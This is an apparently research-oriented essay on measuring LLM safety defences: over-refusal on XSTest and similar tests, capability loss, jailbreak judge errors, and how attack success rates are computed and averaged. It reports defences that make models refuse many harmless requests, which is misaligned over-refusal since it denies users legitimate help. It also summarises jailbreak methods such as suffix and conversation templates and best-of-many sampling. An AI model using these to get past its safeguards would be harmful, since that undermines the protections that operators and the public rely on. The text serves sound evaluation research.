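XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is a common test of over-refusal. They wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word that has a violent meaning elsewhere, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. The 200 unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will therefore do badly on either the safe or the unsafe prompts.

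A model can also partly refuse a request, for instance by lecturing the user about killing before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38% counting only full refusals, or 59.6% counting partial refusals as well.

XSTest cannot measure how many real users a model would turn away. Its prompts are single English questions with no earlier conversation, and some are contrived, such as a question about why white grapes should not have kids. If one harmless request in a hundred resembled these prompts, a model that refused two thirds of them and nothing else would turn away less than 1% of harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues add that the test can reveal specific weaknesses in a model, but passing it does not establish general strength. They included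 the unsafe prompts for contrast, not as a full safety test.

Other prompt sets can fill some of the gaps. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers 580 single prompts and a separate set of multi-turn conversations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on both XSTest and 1,000 ordinary user queries. The defences generally refused more of XSTest, but a filter that blocks improbable-looking text also refused many of the ordinary queries, a failure unrelated to sensitive words. XSTest may now be too easy for the strongest commercial models, though not for small research models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models on prompts from several such collections and found the older collections close to saturated.

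### The Safe Transformer's results

Feng and colleagues ran XSTest on all three arms. The table shows the Safe Transformer in automatic mode with the last-token rule.

| Arm | Safe prompts answered (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Sum minus 100 | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.8 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 5.2 |
| SFT baseline | 84.8 | 55.0 | 39.8 | 15.2 |
| Safe Transformer | 32.8 | 99.5 | 32.3 | 67.2 |

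The Safe Transformer refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts. It also refused 168 of the 250 safe ones, compared with 13 for the starting model. The version that averages the logits, which had the headline ASR of 2.15%, answered one fewer safe prompt.

The fourth column is a simple way to combine the two rates. A model that refuses everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. A model that answers everything also scores 0, as does one that decides by coin toss, on average. A perfect model scores 100. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging models, uses an equivalent score that runs from 50 for chance to 100 for a perfect model. Some of the eleven methods it compares changed rank overall when this score replaced the plain refusal rate.

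The Safe Transformer comes last by this measure, but the margin is not convincing. Its score is 7.5 points below the SFT baseline's, and with so few prompts the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the two results are independent. The sum also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The Safe Transformer's rate of correct refusals is 44.5 points higher than the SFT baseline's, and its rate of wrong refusals is 52 points higher. If safe and unsafe prompts are equally common, the Safe Transformer is the better choice for anyone who thinks an unsafe answer is at least 1.17 times as bad as a wrong refusal (52/44.5). If safe prompts of this kind were 100 times as common as unsafe ones, an unsafe answer would have to be 117 times as bad.

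### Better discrimination or a stricter threshold

A safety mechanism can lower the ASR by making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it refuse more readily, but only the first is an advance in safety technique.

To separate them, researchers plot each arm as a point, called its operating point, with the percentage of safe prompts refused on the horizontal axis and the percentage of unsafe prompts refused on the vertical axis. A detector with an adjustable threshold traces a curve of such points, known as a ROC curve, from (0, 0), where it refuses nothing, to (100, 100), where it refuses everything. A sensible detector's curve is concave, rising steeply at first because the detector refuses the clearest cases first, then flattening. Better discrimination lifts the curve towards the top left corner, while a stricter threshold only moves the model to the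 right along it.

The three arms are at (5.2, 42.0), (15.2, 55.0) and (67.2, 99.5). Joining them by straight lines, together with the two end points, gives these slopes:

- from refusing nothing to the starting model, 42.0/5.2 = 8.1
- from there to the SFT baseline, 13.0/10.0 = 1.3
- from there to the Safe Transformer, 44.5/52.0 = 0.86
- from there to refusing everything, 0.5/32.8 = 0.02

Each slope is smaller than the one before, so a single concave curve can pass through all three points. The results are therefore consistent with three models that discriminate equally well and differ only in strictness. Each arm may instead have its own curve, but the results don't show that the bottleneck made the model any better at recognising harm.

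The Safe Transformer's refusals are far from indiscriminate, however. If the SFT baseline also refused at random until it had refused 67.2% of the safe prompts, it would have to refuse 61.3% of those it now answers, because 15.2 + 0.613 × 84.8 = 67.2. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts would rise to 55.0 + 0.613 × 45.0 = 82.6%, leaving about 35 of the 200 answered. The Safe Transformer answered only one, so its classifier's output clearly contains real information about harm.

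Even small changes in training can shift the operating point. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), changing one setting of a fine-tuning method raised over-refusal from 17.4% to 61.3%, with no consistent gain in safety. So two arms may differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to the mechanism under test.

### Whether the test is too hard

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the over-refusal. They say it occurs because XSTest's safe prompts deliberately use sensitive words and lie on an ambiguous boundary, where their classifier tends to label prompts unsafe.

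This is partly right. The classifier passed nearly all ordinary instructions held out from training, so the Safe Transformer probably refuses few everyday requests, though the test was easy because those instructions came from the same dataset as the training examples. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal a reasonable tradeoff for a much safer model. They suggest that a developer might choose to refuse questions about staging a massacre for a TV show, because harmful requests are so often disguised as fiction.

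But the safe prompts are hard only for a model that judges them by their vocabulary. Röttger and colleagues call them clearly safe, and few people would hesitate over the request about the Python process, which the Safe Transformer refused. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 6.4% of the safe ones. A model with a billion parameters probably couldn't match that, but ordinary fine-tuning can achieve much of that separation on a somewhat larger model. The Llama-3-8B that Zhang and colleagues trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones, for a combined score of 66.8. The starting model in Feng and colleagues' own experiment answered 94.8% of the same safe prompts.

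The training data seems a more likely cause, because vocabulary alone is nearly enough to tell its everyday instructions from its harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts full of alarming words might fix much of the problem without changing the architecture.

### Comparing at equal over-refusal

The threshold for the Safe Transformer's safety logit need not be zero. Lowering it would let more prompts through, and testing a range of values would show, without retraining, the model's whole curve of unsafe prompts refused against harmless prompts refused. A fair test would use prompts outside the test set to find the lower threshold at which the Safe Transformer refuses the same share of harmless prompts as the baseline. It would then compare refusals of unsafe prompts and repeat the attacks at that threshold.

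To beat the SFT baseline while refusing the same 15.2% of safe prompts, the Safe Transformer would need to refuse more than 55.0% of the unsafe ones. The published figures give a rough lower bound on the share it would refuse. When an operator held the bit at 1, the model refused 4.8% of the safe prompts and 39.0% of the unsafe ones. Using the classifier for a random sixth of all prompts and holding the bit at 1 for the rest would raise these rates to about 15.2% and 49.1%. A real threshold should do better than this random mix, but nobody has measured by how much.

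The outcome depends on logits that Feng and colleagues have not published. If the question about the Python process has a logit of −3, a threshold of −5 would release it and still stop most harmful prompts, whose logits averaged about −14. If its logit is −13, no threshold will help much. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which tests filters against requests hidden in images, found that changing the threshold gave similarly little help for some filters. With over-refusal limited to 35%, the only usable setting for four of the five filters was one that blocked nothing.

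The baseline also needs a curve. A plain fine-tuned model has no obvious threshold, but the adjustable refusal marker from *Refusal Tokens* provides one. The paper uses it to plot correct against mistaken refusals for Llama 3 8B. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled the ones to refuse, models with markers had a better curve than those without. If the baseline has no marker, researchers can retrain it with different proportions of refusals, which requires a training run for each point.

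*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* shows how much the choice of threshold matters when comparing two filters. The simple filter blocks prompts with a harm score of at least 0.5. The two-step filter blocks only prompts that score at least 0.9 and checks the model's answer to those that score between 0.3 and 0.9. At these settings, the simple filter let the model answer 17 of 720 harmful prompts and wrongly refused 27 of XSTest's 250 safe ones. The two-step filter had 40 harmful answers and 10 wrong refusals, so neither was better on both counts. After both filters were retuned to the same rate of wrong refusals, the two-step filter had a modest advantage on the prompts used for tuning, but this advantage was inconsistent on separate prompts.

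The choice of harmful prompts can hide the effect of the threshold. Switching from the simple filter to the more permissive one raised the number of prompts answered from 2 to 3 of AdvBench's 520 blunt requests, but from 15 to 37 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could change a filter's strictness substantially and see almost no difference in ASR.

### Whole curves for UpSafe°C

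Sun and colleagues gave UpSafe°C, which adds safety experts to three layers of a model, an adjustable "safety temperature", τ, that runs from 0 to 1. For every token, the system adds (0.5 − τ) × C to the router's score for the original layer and (τ − 0.5) × C/3 to its score for each of the three safety experts, where C is a constant. These adjustments are zero at τ = 0.5, and raising τ shifts the router's preference from the original layer towards the safety experts. The system also divides all scores by a number that is about 0.5 in the middle of the range and close to zero at either end, so the router mixes experts in the middle and makes nearly all-or-nothing choices at the ends.

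They tested eleven settings and plotted safety on WildJailbreak against the share of XSTest's safe prompts answered, so they could compare training recipes by their whole curves. Two-stage training gave a better curve than single-stage training on all six models, which is stronger evidence for two-stage training than comparing any single point from each curve.

Ordinary SFT has no such control, but comparing single points is informative enough here. At τ = 0.5, UpSafe°C had a lower average ASR than SFT on every model and also answered more of XSTest's safe prompts, though on two models by only one prompt. Greater strictness alone cannot produce both improvements.

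Another experiment allows comparisons at equal over-refusal. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are training methods that change a model's internal representations of harmful content. SafeKey and SafePath are designed for reasoning models. The ASRs below are 100 minus the average safety rate on six sets of harmful requests.

| Starting model | Method | Average ASR (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) |
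|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Circuit Breakers | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| | UpSafe°C, τ = 0.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| | RepBend | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| | UpSafe°C, τ = 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SafePath | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| | SafeKey | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| | UpSafe°C, τ = 0.5 | 17.8 | 17.2 |
| | UpSafe°C, τ = 0.8 | 11.8 | 20.8 |

At equal over-refusal, UpSafe°C beat Circuit Breakers by 1.3 points, which could be chance, and RepBend by 4.7. On the reasoning model, SafePath would look safer than UpSafe°C if only τ = 0.5 were reported, but at τ = 0.8 UpSafe°C had a lower ASR and refused far fewer safe prompts. The comparison still somewhat favors UpSafe°C, because the other methods appear at only one setting each and might have done better at others.

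Measured over-refusal depends on how researchers count partial refusals. On 1,000 difficult harmless prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, UpSafe°C fully refused 30.1% and SFT 39.9%. UpSafe°C partly refused another 9.7%, and SFT another 1.0%. Counting partial refusals raises the totals to 39.8% and 40.9%, which reduces UpSafe°C's advantage from 9.8 percentage points to 1.1.

### Lost ability

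Even a model that answers every harmless request can answer worse than before. Feng and colleagues tested their three arms on school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Easy) and choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag).

| Test | Starting model (% correct) | SFT baseline (% correct) | Safe Transformer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.1 | 33.6 | 24.0 |
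| MMLU | 46.2 | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| HellaSwag | 44.8 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |

The Safe Transformer lost 12.1 points in mathematics, a third of the starting model's score. Feng and colleagues offer two explanations: the training data contained no mathematics, and the bottleneck may discard patterns that step-by-step arithmetic needs. Their SFT baseline trained on the same helpful answers, also without mathematics, and lost only 2.5 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the bottleneck or the way they trained it. A helpful-only baseline is therefore quite a good control for ability, although it is a poor one for safety.

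The paper doesn't make clear which version of the Safe Transformer produced these scores. The caption gives the setting as a safety bit of 1 in "auto mode", but elsewhere the paper describes a fixed bit as manual mode. If an operator fixed the bit, the scores describe a model with its protection switched off. If the classifier set it, some of the lost points may come from refusals of questions about topics such as poisons or computer security.

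Every test should use the same configuration, because a user can only run one at a time. The Safe Transformer answered 95.2% of XSTest's safe prompts with the bit held at 1, but its ASR of 2.15% was measured in automatic mode, so the two figures don't describe the same configuration. UpSafe°C's evaluation is better in this respect because it measures ability at several settings. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% as τ rose from 0.25 to 1.0, compared with 71.2% for the starting model.

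### Seven defences on seven models

The widest view of these costs comes from Mai, Hong and colleagues, in *You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, a study presented at the 2025 Web Conference. They applied seven jailbreak defences to seven models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT families, though the fine-tuned defences were available for only three of the models. They measured:

- ability, with 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of 57 subjects
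- ASR, with about 3,000 attacks made by disguising AdvBench requests in six ways
- over-refusal, with 500 prompts that only look harmful, half of them labelled harmless and half controversial

The table shows five of the combinations, before and after adding the defence. The ASR is the mean of the six attacks' published rates.

| Model and defence | Correct answers (%) | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
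|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, examples of refusals in the prompt | 31 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 46 → 91 |
| GPT-3.5, reminder to be responsible | 65 → 66 | 49 → 16 | 8 → 38 |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned with SafeUnlearn | 48 → 49 | 56 → 4 | 11 → 40 |
| Mistral v0.2, fine-tuned with SafeUnlearn | 18 → 50 | 66 → 10 | 7 → 42 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned with CST | 66 → 62 | 2 → 3 | 19 → 95 |

Over-refusal rose steeply in every row, including the three in which the number of correct answers held steady or rose, so a test of ability cannot stand in for a test of over-refusal. Llama 3 with CST became the nearest thing in the study to a model that refuses everything, and did not even have a lower ASR to show for it. (Some refusals of the controversial prompts may be defensible, but at 95% the model must have refused most of the harmless ones too.)

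The ability scores partly reflect formatting, because Mai and colleagues marked any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. When they read the answers, they found that Mistral's score had jumped from 18% to 50% because it followed the format better. Llama 2's over-refusal was high because the defence put an example of a harmful request and its refusal into the prompt, and the model refused the example instead of responding to the user.

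Mai and colleagues combine the three measurements into an index, the cube root of accuracy × (1 − ASR) × (1 − over-refusal). A model that refuses everything scores zero. SafeUnlearn ranked first at 0.65, undefended models scored 0.63, and CST ranked last at 0.31. But the undefended score is an average over seven models, while SafeUnlearn's covers two and CST's covers one. When each defence is compared with the same models undefended, using the published rates, the index rises from about 0.49 to 0.65 with SafeUnlearn, a gain of about 0.16 rather than 0.02. With CST it falls from about 0.81 to 0.31, a loss of about 0.50 rather than 0.32.

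## Audits of judges, prompts and attacks

Tests of over-refusal and ability show whether a model with a low ASR has become less useful, but the ASR itself may also be misleading. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the ASRs must estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new drug would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second is that each ASR must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A trial would fail this condition if doctors recorded deaths less reliably in one group than in the other.

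### One answer or the best of 392

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat lacks coherence because it measures each attack's success differently. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. They generated one answer to each harmful request for GCG but 392 for their own method, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the judge. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer is.

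If each answer has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability that at least one of K answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The attack would almost certainly count as successful on a request that the model handles safely 99 times out of 100.

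Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request under each of 49 generation settings. The single-answer ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness left the average chance of a harmful answer about the same but spread it over more requests. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% for both single answers and the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the single-answer ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is above 99.9%.

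Repeating a plain request can rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts per request, and the strongest reached an ASR of 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their 31% baseline came from sending each plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request, using highly random sampling, and got an ASR of 83%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

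Applying the same counting rule to every arm makes a comparison coherent, but the choice of rule can still change the gap. The Safe Transformer's classifier takes only the prompt as input and sets the same bit every time, so repeating the prompt gives an attacker no new chance to get past it. An ordinary fine-tuned model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Repeated sampling would therefore probably widen the Safe Transformer's lead, if it keeps refusing at bit 0 when its output is random. Li and Kim's built-in classifier had this kind of advantage over SFT when they tested different sampling settings.

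### How a judge's errors enter the ASR

Let a be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge correctly flags some share of the harmful answers, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the others, its false positive rate (FPR). Among all answers, a share TPR × a are harmful and flagged, and a share FPR × (1 − a) are false alarms. Adding them gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

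In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. Only these error rates fit the figures:

| System | True rate (%) | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
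| B | 50 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The 14-point gap is about as large as the one between the Safe Transformer and its SFT baseline, but here the two systems are equally safe.

A judge's errors distort the comparison less when their rates are the same on both arms. The expected measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. If there is no true gap, the expected measured gap is zero. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 8.

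Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### What human audits found

The largest of these audits is also the most pessimistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and obtained human labels for 6,642 answers. A first judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged every one of these answers as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

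The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of which humans had labeled harmful. Accuracy was often close to the 50% that guessing would give. The HarmBench judge, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this task, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, which matters for research prototypes with a billion parameters. On some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label, so agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy.

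These accuracies don't apply to a whole safety test. People labelled only answers that the first judge had flagged, so the sample leaves out nearly all the plain refusals that judges find easy and can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers and found much higher accuracies. On 400 answers that included refusals, the best method, JADES, was right 92.3% of the time and the HarmBench judge 88.3%. On 330 answers without refusals, JADES was right 95.2% of the time.

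When few attacks succeed, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. A hypothetical judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% is right about 95% of the time on a model that gives harmful answers to 2% of attacks. The reported ASR is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the flagged answers are harmful. The judge's false alarms matter most for well-defended models because their true rates are low.

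Style can alter a judge's error rates even when the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. New human labels for the story versions matched the old ones completely. The judges' verdicts did not:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original → story (%) | Harmless answers flagged, original → story (%) |
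|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 → 36 | 22 → 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 → 70 | 10 → 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 → 12 | 12 → 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 → 2 | 12 → 18 |

The HarmBench judge was tested on only 50 harmful answers, so its change from 12% to 36% is a change from 6 missed answers to 18. Still, if 20% of a model's answers are harmful, this judge's rates in the table give an expected ASR of 35% in the original style and 24% in the story style. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. Any fine-tuning can change how a model writes, so a judge's error rates may differ between a safety method and its baseline even if neither was designed to influence the judge.

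Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found a higher false positive rate when judging models trained with Circuit Breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this defence as training a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe content. A judge may well mistake such text for compliance, because it contains neither help nor a refusal. If the judge in the UpSafe°C experiments had the same weakness, false positives might explain some or all of UpSafe°C's 1.3-point lead over Circuit Breakers.

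Judges can also undercount successful attacks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against human labels on current commercial models and found an FPR of only 2.3%, but the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes, including 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. At these overall rates, a true ASR of 20% would be measured as about 17%.

Human labels also depend on how a successful attack is defined. The leaderboard's labellers counted generic or hedged answers as failed attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted answers with some relevant information and significant caveats as harmful, even if they were incorrect. Two careful audits could therefore label the same answer differently, and a judge that agrees with one will look inaccurate in the other.

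### Short refusals and long answers

Feng and colleagues don't name the judge they used for the Safe Transformer's attack results, so readers cannot look up its error rates. The formula implies that if a judge flags harmful answers at least as often as harmless ones, its FPR cannot be higher than the expected ASR. The FPR was therefore probably no more than about 2% on the Safe Transformer's answers, but it could have been as high as about 17% on the SFT baseline's answers.

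The judge may plausibly have made fewer false alarms on the Safe Transformer because that model's refusals are so uniform, though nobody has tested this. All twelve refusal templates are single sentences of at most nine words, with no content that could look harmful. The baseline's answers are longer and more varied. Some may be off topic or give useless advice without refusing, and a judge could count these as successful attacks.

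The rule-based judge in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) would produce this asymmetry. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list or is shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. All twelve templates are shorter than 50 characters, so the judge would always count them as refusals, but it would count a useless answer of 50 characters or more as a success if it contained no listed phrase. The paper acknowledges known defects in the rule and reports its results only for comparison.

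Language-model judges may rely on superficial cues such as apologies. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge could score well by associating apologies with safety. Adding an apology could shift judges' preferences between two answers by up to 98%.

Other evidence suggests that refusals can make judging harder. The human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the paper's judge labelled many real refusals as compliance. In Mu's comparison, JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers in the set with refusals and 3.9% in the set without them. The two sets used different models and attacks, so this comparison does not directly test whether refusals make judging easier, but it does not support the idea that they always do.

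Judge errors could have a large effect on the comparison. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers from both systems, but wrongly flagged 10% of the baseline's harmless answers and none of the Safe Transformer's, the true attack success rates would be 2.4% for the Safe Transformer and 8.2% for the baseline. The gap would be 5.8 points instead of 14.44, before any allowance for the difference in training data.

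### Prompts that are not really harmful

An accurate judge does not help if the prompts do not ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. Models answered 31% to 52% of the unmodified prompts, and as many as 94% in some categories. One prompt in the adult category asked for tips on using dating apps, which the policies do not forbid under any reasonable reading.

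They then compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, and Llama 3 refused it. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* write campaign material but named no candidate or audience, so a general answer did little or nothing that the policy prohibited. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category as evidence that models were vulnerable.

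Policies also change. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even newer models answered some plain requests from JailbreakBench, another common collection, and suggests that some of these requests may no longer violate updated policies. It cites GuidedBench, which keeps only direct, answerable requests that modern models refuse. This filter removes many doubtful prompts, but the selection depends on which models are used, and a model that refuses too much could help keep a harmless prompt in the set.

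Harmless prompts in an attack set favour models that over-refuse, because refusing these prompts improves a model's ASR even though the same behaviour lowers its XSTest score. The SFT baseline answers 84.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the Safe Transformer answers 32.8%. If a tenth of an attack set consisted of similar prompts, and the judge counted every answer as a success, then at these rates they would add 0.1 × (84.8 − 32.8) = 5.2 points to the Safe Transformer's apparent lead over the SFT baseline.

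### Answer length and decoding settings

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and the limit can affect the ASR. HarmBench found that the ASR fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the answers became safer, because adding text to a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They think it more likely that the judge's error rates change with length.

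Giving every arm the same token limit is sensible but does not remove the problem. A limit of 100 tokens would leave a refusal template intact but cut off many of a baseline's answers. For those answers, but not for the template, the judge would have to decide whether an introduction and half a list amounted to substantive help.

Decoding settings, which control how a model chooses each token, can also distort attack success rates. Beyer and colleagues criticise evaluations that only ever choose the most probable token, which gives one reproducible answer per prompt. A model that would comply in 30% of random samples may refuse in that answer and seem safe. Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the judge's verdicts estimates how often the model complies. Counting only the most harmful answer estimates what a persistent attacker could obtain. Both estimates are useful, but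 a comparison has to use the same one for every arm.

Attacks fixed in advance can also make a new defence look stronger than it is, because attacks adapted to that defence may succeed where the fixed ones fail.

### Checking and correcting the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for each method. In one of their examples, a difference in attack success was statistically significant with the automated judge (p = 0.004) but not after people regraded the answers (p = 0.38). They also compared two automated judges on 5,269,564 answers, but without human labels, even a comparison of that size can only measure how often the judges disagree.

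The hand-checked answers should include some that the judge did not flag. Checking only flagged answers gives the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by this precision, and in one of its comparisons the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest after the correction. The product is TPR × a, which removes false alarms but still omits the harmful answers that the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that language-model judges mostly erred by missing harmful answers, whereas a dedicated classifier flagged too many answers. It favors dedicated classifiers for this reason, but in Mu's comparison JADES, which relies on a language model, did better than the HarmBench classifier. Researchers therefore need to check whichever judge they use on their own data.

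If the human labels provide both error rates, rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives an equivalent correction for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The correction works only if the judge flags harmful and harmless answers at different rates, and even a highly accurate judge may flag them at similar rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the uncertainty of the corrected figure must account for both the human-labelled sample and the test itself.

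The error rates must also come from the arm being corrected. Correcting systems A and B above with their own error rates gives (46 − 16)/60 = 50% and (60 − 30)/60 = 50%, which is right for both. Pooling the human labels from the two systems would give a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, and therefore corrected rates of 38% and 62%. The correction would widen a false gap of 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each target system and, where relevant, each attack.

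The published rates imply that the judge flagged only 129 answers from the Safe Transformer version with the 2.15% ASR, few enough for one person to read them all. The SFT baseline has several hundred flagged answers, and a random sample of 100 would show whether many of them were false alarms. A sample of 100 unflagged answers from each arm would give some indication of what the judge missed.

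## Averaging attack success rates across benchmarks

The Safe Transformer's overall ASR of 2.15% is an average of twelve rates. Feng and colleagues tested each arm on three sets of harmful questions, putting every question in each of four prompt templates. Eleven of the twelve rates are below 4%, and the other is 18.6%. Even if the judge scored every response correctly, a reader would need to know how the paper combined these rates, because different summaries measure different things and can rank the same models differently.

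### Four summaries of the same results

Call the ASR for one benchmark under one template a cell. Researchers can summarise a table of such cells in at least four ways:

- The benchmark average is the mean of the benchmarks' scores, with each benchmark weighted equally. It estimates how often attacks succeed on a typical benchmark.
- The question-weighted average is the mean over all questions, so larger benchmarks count for more. If every question appears under every template, it is simply the share of all attacks in the test that succeeded.
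- The worst cell is the highest ASR in the table. It estimates what an attacker could achieve by finding the weakest combination and using it every time.
- The share of questions broken by at least one template describes a more persistent attacker, who tries every template on each question and needs only one to work.

If three benchmarks have n₁, n₂ and n₃ questions and mean ASRs of r₁, r₂ and r₃ over the templates, the two averages are

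benchmark average = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3

question-weighted average = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The last two summaries can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and one template breaks only the first while another breaks only the second. Both averages and the worst cell are 50%, but an attacker who tries both templates gets a harmful answer to every question. A well-known convention in image classifier research uses the stricter kind of summary. Under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks from 2020, a classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

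### The Safe Transformer's twelve rates

AdversarialQA has 500 questions, mostly phrased as elaborate instructions. DangerousQA has 200 short, direct questions, and CatQA has 550 across categories such as drugs and cybercrime. The standard template sends the question unchanged. Chain-of-Thought (CoT) adds an instruction to reason step by step, Chain-of-Utterances (CoU) puts the question into a conversation for the model to continue, and the suffix template adds text at the end. The Safe Transformer's figures below are for the version that averages its safety logits, which produced the main reported result.

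| Benchmark | Template | Starting model, ASR (%) | SFT baseline, ASR (%) | Safe Transformer, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | Standard | 33.20 | 6.40 | 3.40 |
| | CoT | 35.60 | 21.40 | 3.80 |
| | CoU | 10.80 | 6.60 | 0.00 |
| | Suffix | 29.60 | 5.80 | 18.60 |
| | Mean | 27.30 | 10.05 | 6.45 |
| DangerousQA | Standard | 13.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 |
| | CoT | 33.50 | 19.00 | 0.00 |
| | CoU | 16.50 | 28.00 | 0.00 |
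| | Suffix | 5.00 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| | Mean | 17.00 | 14.25 | 0.00 |
| CatQA | Standard | 34.91 | 18.73 | 0.00 |
| | CoT | 50.18 | 30.55 | 0.00 |
| | CoU | 11.09 | 36.36 | 0.00 |
| | Suffix | 16.18 | 16.18 | 0.00 |
| | Mean | 28.09 | 25.46 | 0.00 |

The published overall figures are benchmark averages:

- starting model: (27.30 + 17.00 + 28.09) / 3 = 24.13%
- SFT baseline: (10.05 + 14.25 + 25.46) / 3 = 16.59%
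- Safe Transformer: (6.45 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2.15%

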